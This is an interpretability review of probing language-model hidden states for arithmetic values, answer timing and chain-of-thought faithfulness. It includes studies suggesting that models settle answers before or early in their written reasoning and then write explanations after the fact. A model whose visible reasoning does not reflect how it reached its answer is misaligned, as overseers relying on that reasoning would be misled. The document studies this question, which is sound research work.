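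It can still get many of them right. Of the 100 pairs of single digits, 75 have a sum between 5 and 14, and no two sums in that range end in the same digit. A linear classifier can therefore be set to get all 75 of these right, for a score of 75%. A logistic regression fitted to all 100 pairs would score 10%, no better than guessing, because each last digit is equally common for every value of a and for every value of b, so neither copy alone helps to predict it. But if a study includes only sums below 10, the last digit is the whole sum, and the copies are enough for a perfect score.

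The copy ceiling, the best score a probe could reach from separate copies, therefore depends on the problems and on how researchers fit the probe. They have to measure it for each study.

Carries are easier than last digits to read from copies of the problem's digits. A carry occurs when two digits and any earlier carry add up to 10 or more, and a linear classifier can easily check whether a sum reaches a threshold. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for carries did about equally well across layers and token positions, which copies of the digits could explain. When the researchers shifted the hidden states along the probes' directions, the carries did not change as predicted.

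### Present, copied, combined and computed

A successful probe can mean several things. The table gives an example of each, for a version of the problem in which Mia starts with 42 stickers and then buys or gives away 7.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Changing the value alone changes the state in a way that a probe can recognise in other questions | The state differs consistently between 42 and 43 |
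| Copied | The state holds the value of a single number or word from the prompt | The state holds 42 and 7 separately |
| Combined | The state depends on several inputs jointly, in a way that separate copies can't explain | The state holds some mixture of 42 and 7 |
| Computed | The combination changes with the operation that the problem needs | The state holds 49 if Mia buys 7, and 35 if she gives 7 away |

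A model may compute a value without using it in its answer. Testing whether it uses the value requires changing the model's internal state and observing the output.

### Number codes and control tasks

There is good evidence that language models encode numbers roughly linearly. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave three open-weight models 9,000 addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. They trained regressions to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from the hidden states. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, and probes with an extra nonlinear layer were not clearly better.

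The high correlations are less impressive than they look. Each length from two to ten digits was equally common, so the number of digits alone accounts for about 99% of the variation in the logarithms. The first layer's probe predicted nearly the same value for all numbers of a given length. Predictions became much more accurate in the middle layers, but no layer's probe got even half of the numbers to within 1%.

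A probe might also learn a task from its training data even if the hidden states contain nothing relevant. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words by part of speech, using states from ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave each word a fixed random label, so "sticker" might always be labelled a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label.

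Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's high accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 points while barely lowering its accuracy.

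Later researchers disputed what random labels measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task with random labels is pure memorisation, so the task is quite unlike one in natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that seemed highly selective by another test still scored 74.5% on random labels. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe.

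A control can also test for one particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching with a given state from a chain of thought will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

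None of these controls addresses the copying problem. Suppose researchers assign a random label to every pair of numbers and test the probe on new pairs. The probe will do no better than chance on the random labels, but it can get every sum right by adding the copies of the two numbers in the model's state. Its selectivity will then be as high as possible even though the model hasn't added the numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". For a sum, that is true only in the sense that the state contains enough information to compute it.

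As a control, Zhu and colleagues drew a random number for each question, with as many digits as the two operands, and trained a probe to predict it. The probes predicted the operands much better than the random number, which is good evidence that the states contain more about the operands than their length. At positions before the second operand, the probe for that operand did no better than the control, as expected.

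The random number is unrelated to the operands except in length, so copies of the operands help to predict only how many digits it has. They help much more with the sum. Both operands in each question had the same number of digits, so log₂(a + b) is roughly the average of log₂ a and log₂ b, plus 1, with an error of at most about 0.8 on a scale from about 4 to 34. Zhu and colleagues read the model's output from the last token, where the operands are also readable, though less accurately. Reading the output there can't by itself show that the model had done the addition, although they also ran separate interventions on the states.

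### Ten versions of the same question

Failed probes can mislead as well. Shalev Merin, an independent researcher, trained an ordinary probe to read the last digit of the largest number in a word problem from the state at the last prompt token. It scored 40.8%, exactly the same as always guessing the most common digit. Taken at face value, this would mean that the state at the end of the prompt held no information about a number printed in the question.

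Merin then tested this with minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single token. For each of 77 questions, Merin picked a number and made ten versions that differed only in that number's last digit. In the sticker problem, Mia might start with any number of stickers from 30 to 39. Merin did this with a second number for some questions, which gave 137 families of ten in all.

Subtracting the average of a family's ten states from each state removes what they have in common, including the story and the other numbers, and leaves the effect of the digit. Merin trained probes on these differences and tested them on questions from other templates.

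They tested two Qwen models and two Ouro models. Ouro is a looped model, which passes its hidden states through the same layers up to four times. Some researchers hope that the extra loops work as a hidden chain of thought. The table shows how often each probe read the digit correctly at the last prompt token. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10.

| Probe | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
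|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.79 on average | 0.88 on average | 0.85 on average |
| Ordinary probe | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| Best ordinary probe, 5,249 training questions | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Best ordinary probe, 45,249 training questions | not tested | 0.31 | not tested | 0.52 |

The digit is therefore present in all four models, but ordinary probes mostly miss it. This seems to be mainly because changing one digit alters the state much less than changing the story does. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten versions of a question was only 5% to 7% of the spread between questions.

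The minimal-pair probe needs other versions of the same question, so it can show that a digit is present but can't be used to identify it from a single new prompt. More training data might improve the ordinary probes, since a few of their scores were still rising slowly. If a study trains probes on a few dozen templates and finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that a value is absent.

Merin also added an irrelevant sentence about a nearby park with 43 red benches. In Ouro-1.4B, minimal-pair probes decoded the last digit of the 43 with 0.96 to 1.00 accuracy and the colour with 0.99 to 1.00. A probe trained only on numbers that the problem needed could also decode the irrelevant number, with 0.78 to 0.97 accuracy. Decoding a number at the end of the prompt therefore doesn't show that it matters to the solution. Every token that Merin varied was detectable there, so a probe for a computed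 value may well be detecting the inputs instead.

Ordinary probes do much better on bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where they read both operands at 0.96 to 1.00. These prompts differ only in their numbers, so no changes in the story interfere with reading the digits. Zhu and colleagues used prompts of this kind, so their results are good evidence about number codes in bare additions, but an ordinary probe may fail to find the same codes in word problems.

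Computed values may be easier to find than copied digits. In small models that Merin trained from scratch, ordinary probes recovered a computed value about as well as minimal pairs did at the position where the model used it. But those prompts had no stories either, and nobody seems to have made this comparison for computed values in a full language model.

### From copied to computed values

Shalev Merin measured the copy ceiling directly to find out whether a hidden state holds more than copies. Merin replaced the state with a list of ten entries for each operand's last digit, with a 1 in the place for that digit and 0s elsewhere. A linear probe trained on these lists can use any function of each digit separately, but not products or other joint functions of the digits. The copy ceiling is this probe's accuracy, and Merin scored each value by how far the accuracy of the probe on the real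 states exceeded it.

The idea comes from *Conditional probing* (2021), which compares a probe given only baseline information with one also given the hidden state. If the hidden state only repeats the baseline information, the second probe performs no better than the first.

On bare additions, a probe on Ouro-1.4B's state read the last digit of the sum with 0.71 accuracy, against a copy ceiling of 0.10. This is weaker evidence that the model had already added the numbers than it appears, because a + b and a − b are always both odd or both even, and a probe that detects only whether the result is odd or even would beat chance on the last digit of either. In a second study, Merin avoided this problem by using the remainder after division by 5. The probe then beat the ceiling by 0.37 for a + b and by 0.46 for a − b. Since the questions never asked for a difference, these results suggest that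 the state combined the operands, but not necessarily that the model had computed the sum.

A network can easily produce such combinations. If a layer multiplies parts of the codes for the two digits together, many functions of the pair become readable at once, whether or not they are needed to solve the problem. Merin calls this generic mixing.

Changing the operation can separate mixing from computing. Merin wrote each problem in two versions, one in which a friend gives the character b stickers and one in which the friend takes b stickers away. If the model computes the intermediate total, its state should favour a + b in the first version and a − b in the second. The test combines two differences:

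D₊ = signal for a + b, minus signal for a − b, when the problem needs a + b

D₋ = signal for a − b, minus signal for a + b, when the problem needs a − b

I = (D₊ + D₋)/2

If a state favours differences whatever the problem, D₋ rises and D₊ falls by the same amount, so I does not change. A positive I means that the state follows the operation.

Merin first used probe accuracy as the signal and tested the method on a case with a known answer. Qwen2.5-7B had to write the sum or difference of two digits, and it was correct 91% of the time. One token before it wrote the result, the score I was only 0.017, below the threshold of 0.05, so the test missed a value that the model was about to write. At that point, probes could read even random functions of the two digits with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00, so accuracy could not distinguish the function the model needed from the others.

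The replacement measures how strongly the state varies with each value. It first removes the part of the state that copies of the inputs can explain, then calculates the share of the remaining variance that a + b or a − b accounts for. Merin divides I by N, where N is the average share for whichever combination the problem needs.

Merin built 420 sets of synthetic states to decide how large I/N had to be. The sets contained copies and generic mixing but no term for the needed value. The largest ratio among them was 0.19, so Merin set the threshold at 0.30, about one and a half times that. The new test then passed two fresh controls, with ratios of 0.65 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 in Mistral-7B. It gave no false positives on another 420 synthetic sets and one in 270 on a different design.

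This mixing baseline also makes the first test's results look weaker. On Ouro-1.4B, the accuracy-based I was 0.157, which is well above 0.05 but only slightly above the 0.14 reached by synthetic states with generic mixing.

Merin applied the new test to Ouro-1.4B on two-step problems much like Mia's. The answer is a ± b − c, and the model never writes the intermediate total. The states come from just before the last digit of the answer, for example after the 4 in 47. These are the shares of the remaining variance.

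| Value | Problems that need a + b | Problems that need a − b |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| a − b | 0.004 | 0.008 |

D₊ is 0.002 and D₋ is 0.007, so I is 0.0045. N is the average of 0.006 and 0.008, or 0.007. The ratio of I to N is about 0.64 with these rounded figures and 0.63 in Merin's calculation, well above the threshold. By this test, Ouro's state holds a combination that changes with the operation.

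However, the signal is very small. Even the needed combination explains less than 1% of the remaining variance, compared with 11% to 15% in the two controls, where the model was about to write the value. The result also depends on D₊. Adjusting for carries and borrows lowers D₊ from 0.002 to 0.001, which would not be significant at the 99% level.

The intermediate total also equals the answer plus c. In Mia's problem, 47 + 13 = 60. Ouro may have worked out 60 on the way to 47, or its state may contain a mixture of 47 and 13. No probe can tell these apart, because both give the same label for every problem. At the last prompt token, before the answer starts, Merin found no clear sign of the total. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that Ouro's loops work through a problem step by step, and Merin leaves open whether the model uses the value.

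### Four stages in a word problem

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for intermediate steps in how language models solve ordinary word problems, mainly using the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B. They propose that the model removes the story, plans the operations, fills in the numbers and then calculates. For the sticker problem, the model would go from Mia and her stickers to "start, add, subtract", then to 30 + 30 − 13, and then to 47.

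They asked the model to answer GSM-Symbolic questions without writing out its working and kept the 1,200 variants it solved. They then read the model's state at every layer just before the final answer. The model solves only 24% of the variants without written working, compared with 95% when it writes a chain of thought, so the analysis covers an unusual selection of problems.

Without using probes, Qu and Gomes measured how similar the states were between variants of one template and between different templates. At layer 22, states from different templates became less alike, but states from variants of the same template stayed as similar as before. The variants' states became less alike only at layer 40, as should happen when their different numbers reach this position.

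The probe results were similar. Each probe was a yes-or-no test, such as whether a given number was one of the operands, so guessing would score 0.5. Qu and Gomes put all variants of a template in either the training data or the test data, because a probe could otherwise score well by matching a story from training to the numbers that went with it.

They then repeated the tests on SVAMP without retuning the method. The table compares the two sets of results.

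| Probe target | GSM-Symbolic | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Story words such as names | 0.78, falling to 0.53 at layer 22 | 0.71, falling to 0.51 at layer 22 |
| Operands | Rise to 0.77 at layer 40 | Rise to 0.71 at layer 40 |
| Final answer | Chance at layer 40, 0.93 at layer 80 | 0.58 at layer 40, 0.95 at layer 80 |

SVAMP has few numerical variants of each problem, so Qu and Gomes made 3,282 by drawing new operands. This let them use within-problem contrasts, in which the "yes" and "no" examples come from the same story. If the sticker problem were the only one in a dataset with the answer 47, a probe for 47 could succeed by recognising stickers. When the "no" examples are also about Mia's stickers but have other answers, such as 40, recognising the story doesn't help the probe.

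Comparing variants of the same problem rules out the story as an explanation for a probe's success, but not the operands, which change between variants along with the answer. Qu and Gomes compare their probes with a shuffled-label baseline, which has the same weakness as a control task. Copies of the operands don't help a probe predict shuffled labels, so a probe that relies on those copies could still beat the baseline.

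The order in which the operands and the answer became readable is some evidence against copying. On SVAMP, the operands became readable at layer 40, but the answer probe scored only 0.58 there. If the probe were computing the answer from copies of the operands, it should have scored well as soon as they became readable. But the copies may have been too noisy at layer 40 and become clearer in later layers. Measuring the copy ceiling at each layer would help settle this.

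The high score at the last layer is also unsurprising, because the model is about to output the answer and the analysis includes only problems that it solved. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that models end up holding the result in the same part of the state whether they counted items, copied a stated number or looked one up in a short list. Reading 47 in the last layers therefore doesn't show how the model obtained it. Similarly, when Qu and Gomes let Llama write a chain of thought first, the probe for the final answer succeeded much earlier, because the answer was already in the text.

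The probes don't detect the planning stage because the same problem can have several correct formulas, so a plan has no single right label. Qu and Gomes instead identified this stage by patching and placed its end at layer 36.

They used PhantomWiki to test whether the stages are specific to arithmetic. PhantomWiki generates fictional biographies and asks questions about family relationships. A question might ask for the mother of someone's husband, so the model has to find the husband first. Relation words such as "mother" were readable at 0.98 by layer 22, much like the operators in SVAMP, which were at 0.90. The answer became perfectly readable only at layer 80.

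The most informative probe tested whether a person was an intermediate step, such as the husband, or an uninvolved person from the same article. Its score stayed near chance until layer 38, reached 0.59 at layer 39 and ended at 0.66. The rise matches the layer at which operands arrive in word problems, but the signal is weak. Qu and Gomes call the experiment a proof of concept.

All these transfer results come only from probes, applied to one model at one position in the prompt. Some of the agreement may reflect how Llama generally moves information towards its output. In two smaller models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B, the stages appeared in the same order on GSM-Symbolic but at different depths. The operands arrived about three quarters of the way through these models' layers, compared with halfway in Llama. The order of the stages therefore seems more likely to generalise than their exact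 depth.

### Wrong answers and structural labels

If a model gives the wrong answer but a probe still reads the right one, the probe can't just be reading the output the model is about to give. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan's *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, on sums of two three-digit numbers. Half of the 800 questions were ones the model got wrong. Probes in the last layers still read the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time.

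One would also expect this from a probe that adds the operands itself, so Sun and colleagues checked which layers the operands could be read from. At layer 5, probes could read every digit of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the sum did well only in much deeper layers. They concluded that the probes were not simply doing the arithmetic and were more likely refining partial information about the result.

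The check is reasonable but not decisive, because later layers may store the operands in a different form that is easier to add. The first digit of the sum is also easy to predict from copies of the operands. Someone who knows only the hundreds and tens digits of two random numbers can work out the hundreds part of their sum about 95% of the time, since the last digits rarely affect it. The last digit of the sum would have been a more demanding test, but Sun and colleagues chose the first because most of the model's errors involved it.

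A better argument comes from a linear regression that Sun and colleagues also tried, which did badly at every layer. If the state had held clean linear codes of both operands, the regression could have added them and rounded the result to the right digit. Its failure suggests that the successful probes were using something else. However, the regression had only 560 training examples and may have failed for lack of data. Sun and colleagues found similar but slightly weaker results in the written steps of GSM8K problems that needed only addition.

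Probing for something that doesn't depend on the numbers also avoids the ambiguity. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on synthetic school problems. All the arithmetic used remainders after division by 23, to keep the calculations simple. They split the problems by the structure of their solutions, so no solution template appeared in both the training and test data. The harder problems had at least 90 trillion possible templates, so a model could not have memorised them all.

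Several of the probes predicted facts about a problem's structure. If the sticker story also mentioned Omar's marbles, one probe would predict whether the number of marbles was needed for the answer. The correct prediction is no, whatever the numbers are, so copies of the numbers can't help the probe. Before the model had written any of its solution, this probe was right about 90% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the difficulty and type of problem. Another probe predicted whether one quantity depended on another, possibly through several intermediate quantities, and was also highly accurate.

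As a control, Ye and colleagues trained the same probes on a model with random weights. These did much worse, so the probes' success depends on what the model learned in training. This doesn't entirely rule out copying, since a trained model may also preserve the text more clearly than a random one. A probe could read "Mia has twice as many stickers as Omar" from a copy of that sentence. But a nearly linear probe could much less easily work out a dependency that runs through several sentences in random order, so the trained model probably did most of that computation.

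Ye and colleagues also probed for the values of quantities as the model wrote its solution. If the solution had already calculated a quantity, the correct label was its value, which the model had therefore already written in the text. Otherwise, the label was a marker for "not yet known". The probe's success shows that the model keeps track of its earlier results, but the model could do this by copying numbers from the text.

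## When the answer forms and whether the model uses it

Suppose a probe reads 47 from a model's hidden state before the model writes out its working for the sticker problem. The claim that the model has already decided on its answer could mean any of the following.

| Claim | Meaning | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can read 47 from the state | Compare the probe with a baseline |
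| Settled | The model would answer 47 if it had to stop now or at any later point | Cut the working off after each step and ask for the answer |
| Used | Later output depends on the 47 in the state | Replace all or part of the state and see what the model writes |

A model can be ready to answer 47 early on and still change its answer if someone inserts a mistake into its working.

### Two-step arithmetic

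Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, investigated when nine open-weight models work out the answers to short symbolic problems. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where the sub-answer B is 5 and the answer A is 6. Every value is a single digit. Three worked examples showed each model a fixed format, in which it copies out the equations and fills in one value at a time.

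They trained a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems, and tested it on another 2,000. No sum in the test problems appeared in the training problems. They counted a value as derived at the first position where the probe for at least one layer was more than 90% accurate.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the chain of thought predicted B with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. Within the chain, the best probes were 97% to 100% accurate. Results were similar in the other eight models, where no probe before the chain exceeded 67.4% for B or 26.0% for A. In five of the nine models, the best accuracy for A before the chain was exactly 17.8%, which is probably the score for always guessing the most common answer. If so, the probes found no sign of the answer in those models before the chain began.

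The 50.5% for B is harder to interpret, since guessing would give only about 20%. In problems with an extra variable C that the answer doesn't need, probes on Qwen2.5-7B read C with 43.7% accuracy before the chain, compared with 47.7% for B. In the 32-billion-parameter version, they read C slightly more accurately than B. The early signal therefore more likely reflects the numbers in each equation than a first step towards the answer.

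Kudo and colleagues then used patching, copying hidden states from a run on one problem into a run on another. If the second run gives the first problem's answer, the copied states affect the answer. States from the written chain often had this effect, especially those from the equation the model was completing or from the last equation that gave a value it needed. States from the question had little effect. The researchers concluded that the model works out its answer as it writes, and that the chain faithfully reflects that computation.

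The patching result supports a narrower conclusion, that the model uses what it has written. Kudo and colleagues kept the text of the chain fixed and let the model produce only the token they were testing. By the time the model reached the final answer, the text already contained "A = 1 + 5", so it could finish the sum without going back to the question. The result doesn't show whether a value in the earlier states influenced what the model wrote, a question that Kudo and colleagues explicitly leave aside.

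The required format also changed how early the values were readable. These are the best probe accuracies, in per cent, before Qwen2.5-7B started its output.

| Output the model had to write | Sub-answer B | Answer A |
|---|---|---|
| All equations, then values | 50.5 | 17.9 |
| "B = 5, A = 6" | 69.7 | 34.8 |
| "A = 6" | 69.1 | 40.8 |

The problems were of the same kind in all three rows, so the timing depends partly on what the model is going to write. The 90% threshold is too strict for the last row, where the model answered 77.8% of problems correctly, because a probe that reads the answer the model is about to write can't be much more accurate than the model. No probe passed the threshold at any position in that row, so by the threshold rule the model never derived the answers it gave, even though most were right.

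*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (Yu, 2024), an earlier study of direct answers, used problems with up to five equations. At the end of the prompt, probes on Qwen2.5-72B recovered the first value and the final answer but hardly any of the intermediate values. Yu suggests that the model relied on experience instead of calculating each step. Failed probes are weak evidence for this, as the minimal-pair results showed. However, reversing the order of the equations cut the model's accuracy on five-step problems from 65.2% to 14.9%, so its method depended heavily on how the problem was laid out.

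### Word problems and the final line

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that answers also form late on GSM8K, so late answers are not limited to problems written with letters. When two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, had to answer after writing only their first step, they gave the correct answer in under 5% of the cases that they eventually got right.

Garcia also examined a common test of which steps matter, in which researchers put errors into one part of a written solution, give it to the model, and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. GSM8K solutions usually end with a line such as "The answer is 47". Errors in the last third of the solution lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 76 points. After Garcia deleted the answer line and kept the working, errors there lowered its accuracy by only 4 points.

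In the first result, the last steps seem to matter most mainly because the model was copying the stated answer. When correct working ended with a wrong answer line, models with 7 billion parameters got almost every problem wrong, but a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. Whether a step appears to matter in such a test therefore depends on both the format of the solution and the model.

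### Answers that appear early

Other studies have found answers much earlier, mostly with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used MMLU, a broad test that relies mainly on recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Both tests have four options per question.

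One study tried to predict the model's final answer at each point in the chain of thought in three ways. A probe read the hidden states so far, a prompt made the model answer immediately, and a second language model, the monitor, read the text so far and reported whether the text had indicated an answer yet. When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe was over 90% confident in its prediction from the first step, but R1 still went through all four options three times.

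They then compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the chain. If the probe is accurate from the start and the monitor catches up gradually, the difference between the two slopes is large. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227. A probe with a constant lead over the monitor would also give a difference near zero, so a small difference doesn't show that the text reveals the answer as soon as the probe can read it. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe was still ahead of the monitor, but it started from a much lower accuracy than on MMLU.

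The type of probe also mattered. Boppana and colleagues used attention probes, which combine the states of many tokens and learn how much weight to give each. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance on the same task. Kudo and colleagues used single-token probes, which might have missed an answer encoded across several tokens.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to test whether a model's answer can be predicted before its chain of thought starts. They gave five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They scored the probes by AUC, which is how often a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. Most scores were above 0.9, but they were between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where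 a chain of thought improved accuracy the most.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction found by the probe affects the answer by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of that direction to its hidden states as it writes. This flipped answers more often than equally large shifts in unrelated directions. In one case, the steered model called Lionel Messi a basketball player and then drew the matching conclusion. But the researchers also steered the tokens of the final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly rather than through an earlier decision. Steering rarely worked in the one reasoning model they tried.

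A misleading chain can change an answer even when a probe can predict that answer in advance. On a task about spotting anachronisms, probes predicted the answers with an AUC of at least 0.988 for every model. Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with a misleading one, every model changed more than half of its answers. When they replaced it with an ellipsis, most answers stayed the same, so the models didn't need the chain to reach those answers.

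Choices of action may also form early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark.

### Settling partway through

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models on open-ended questions from MATH-500, AIME 2025 and ZebraLogic, and on multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond. They cut each chain of thought off after every sentence and made the model answer. The model's confidence usually jumped after a single sentence and then stayed high. They call this jump the commitment boundary.

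The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the chain in Gemma-4-26B but after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B, so its position depended more on the model than on the suite. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) likewise measures how much a model writes after its predicted answer has stopped changing.

Scalena and colleagues also altered 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS's working on AIME problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered numbers before the boundary and in 95% when they altered numbers after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven because, in the first case, they also removed everything after the boundary, which left the model no undamaged later working to use. In the second, it still had all the earlier working.

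These results are compatible with those on two-step arithmetic. Scalena and colleagues discarded every chain for a problem that the model could already answer without one, so they were looking for answers that form during the chain. The model may also complete a solution in the first fifth of a long chain and use the rest to check it. Kudo and colleagues required chains that end as soon as the model reaches the answer, so the answer can hardly form early in them unless it forms before the chain begins.

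Cutting off the chain and prompting for an answer pushes the model to choose one when it might otherwise have continued to compare several. The method therefore measures what the model would answer if it had to stop at that point, which may differ from the answer it has settled on.

### Difficulty, answer labels and numbers

Kudo and colleagues think difficulty explains why their results differ from an earlier version of the work by Cox and colleagues. A model can judge a sentence about sport from remembered facts, but it has to work through a logical deduction. Early probes perform poorly on logical deduction, which supports this explanation. The contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond in R1 also supports it, since questions in both suites have four options and only their content differs.

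Fixed answer labels don't guarantee an early answer, so they can't be the whole explanation. They may still make an early answer easier to detect. Many questions about plausibility share a concept such as "implausible", which a probe can detect whatever the question is about. An arithmetic probe has to distinguish ten digits without a shared concept of this kind.

The studies also set different standards for success. An AUC of 0.9 is a weaker result than 90% accuracy. It corresponds to about 82% accuracy if a probe's scores for "yes" and "no" cases follow normal curves of equal width and the two answers are equally common. On the same assumptions, the probes for anachronisms and social judgements would pass a 90% accuracy threshold, but none of the sport probes would, even though most had an AUC above 0.9.

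It is less clear whether the answer's dependence on the numbers in the question matters. New numbers usually prevent a model from recalling the answer, so it has to calculate. The cause may therefore be the need to calculate rather than the numerical form of the answer. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested the same calculation with both a numerical and a yes-or-no answer, such as how many stickers Mia has left and, separately, whether she has more than 40.

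The studies also used different models. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues could generally read MMLU answers earlier in larger models. R1 itself is about 20 times the size of the largest model Kudo and colleagues tested. A larger model might work out "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" while reading the question, even if a small one doesn't.

### The final answer or the next word

A probe for the final answer may succeed because it detects what the model is about to write next. Suppose the question is who has the most stickers, and the model is about to mention Omar but will eventually answer Mia. A probe that outputs "Mia" at that point has detected the final answer rather than the next name.

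Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, use a test they call emission-controlled probing. They train two probes of the same type at the same position, one to read the candidate the model will mention next and one to read its final answer. They place the probes just before the model first names a wrong candidate, and use only cases where it hasn't yet named the right one.

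On a synthetic reasoning task, the probe for the next mention in Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.966, compared with 0.234 for guessing. The probe for the final answer scored only 0.221, compared with 0.186 for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with 0.867 for the next mention and 0.240 for the final answer. In Qwen, the final-answer probe scored well only when the model was about to write the answer in its conclusion, rising from 0.182 sixteen tokens before that point to 0.857 one token before it.

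Han and colleagues also swapped hidden states within a chain. They replaced the state from just before the model named one candidate with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate in 70.0% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. The experiment was exploratory, and the first result is unsurprising because a state from just before a name must contain whatever the model needs to write it.

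On MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B's final answer was easier to read with a probe than the next option it would mention. The final-answer probe beat its baseline, always guessing the most common letter, by 62.8 percentage points, while the next-mention probe beat its own by 23.0 points. The final-answer probe was well above its baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was wrong, this probe usually predicted the model's wrong answer rather than the correct one, so it was tracking the model's choice.

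The two settings differ in the model, the task, the positions tested and the type of probe, so Han and colleagues can't say which difference reverses the result. They tried to separate the causes by testing two models on both tasks with one method. But on the synthetic task, some of the probes for the next mention failed to fit even their training data, which left no valid comparison.

In an exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, results from the more reliable layer also favoured the final answer. The same model had shown the opposite pattern on the synthetic task, so a change of model alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two tasks' results. But the MMLU run had failed one of the original training checks, and the two experiments still differed in task, positions and type of probe.

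### Readable but unused

Patching a whole state replaces everything the model holds at one position, so it can show that the position matters but not which of its contents matter. Clamping replaces only the part of the state that varies with one chosen value. This part is called a subspace, and researchers estimate it by comparing the average states for different values.

Shalev Merin checked both methods on a question with a hidden intermediate step. The prompt was "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". If X is Lyon, Qwen2.5-7B has to identify France to answer "Paris", but it never writes "France".

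The country could be read from the last token of the prompt with 0.92 to 1.00 accuracy from layer 12 onwards. But up to layer 20, replacing the whole state there with one from a prompt about another country had no effect. At the city's own last token, replacing the whole state produced the other country's capital in 85% of pairs, and clamping only the country did so in 79%. The model therefore used the country at the city's token but did not use it at the end of the prompt through layer 20, although it was equally readable there.

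Clamping a value can give a misleading result if the value's subspace overlaps with a copy of something in the prompt. In two-step arithmetic, the last token of "B = 3 + 2" is the operand 2. Merin clamped B at that token to its value from another problem before Qwen2.5-7B wrote a short chain, and the model wrote the other problem's B in 30% of pairs. After Merin removed the overlap with the copied digit, the clamp worked in only 2% of pairs. Replacing the copied digit alone worked in 96%, so most of the apparent effect of B came from the copy.

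Removing the overlap may also remove much of the value. In one set of tests, it left only 35% to 54% of B's subspace, and control experiments did not show that the clamp could detect a value the model uses when so little of the subspace remains. A failed clamp is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the value, unless the same clamp, at the same strength, succeeds where the model certainly uses the value.

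Carries in longer sums raise the same difficulty. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes attempts to change a carry in Olmo-3-7B by swapping a learned part of its state between problems. The swaps produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of pairs early in post-training and in 12.5% at the end. Patching whole states over eight tokens never produced it. Probes could read the carries about equally well at both stages. The failures could mean that the model doesn't use the carries the probes found, or that the swaps were in the wrong place.

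### Relay tests

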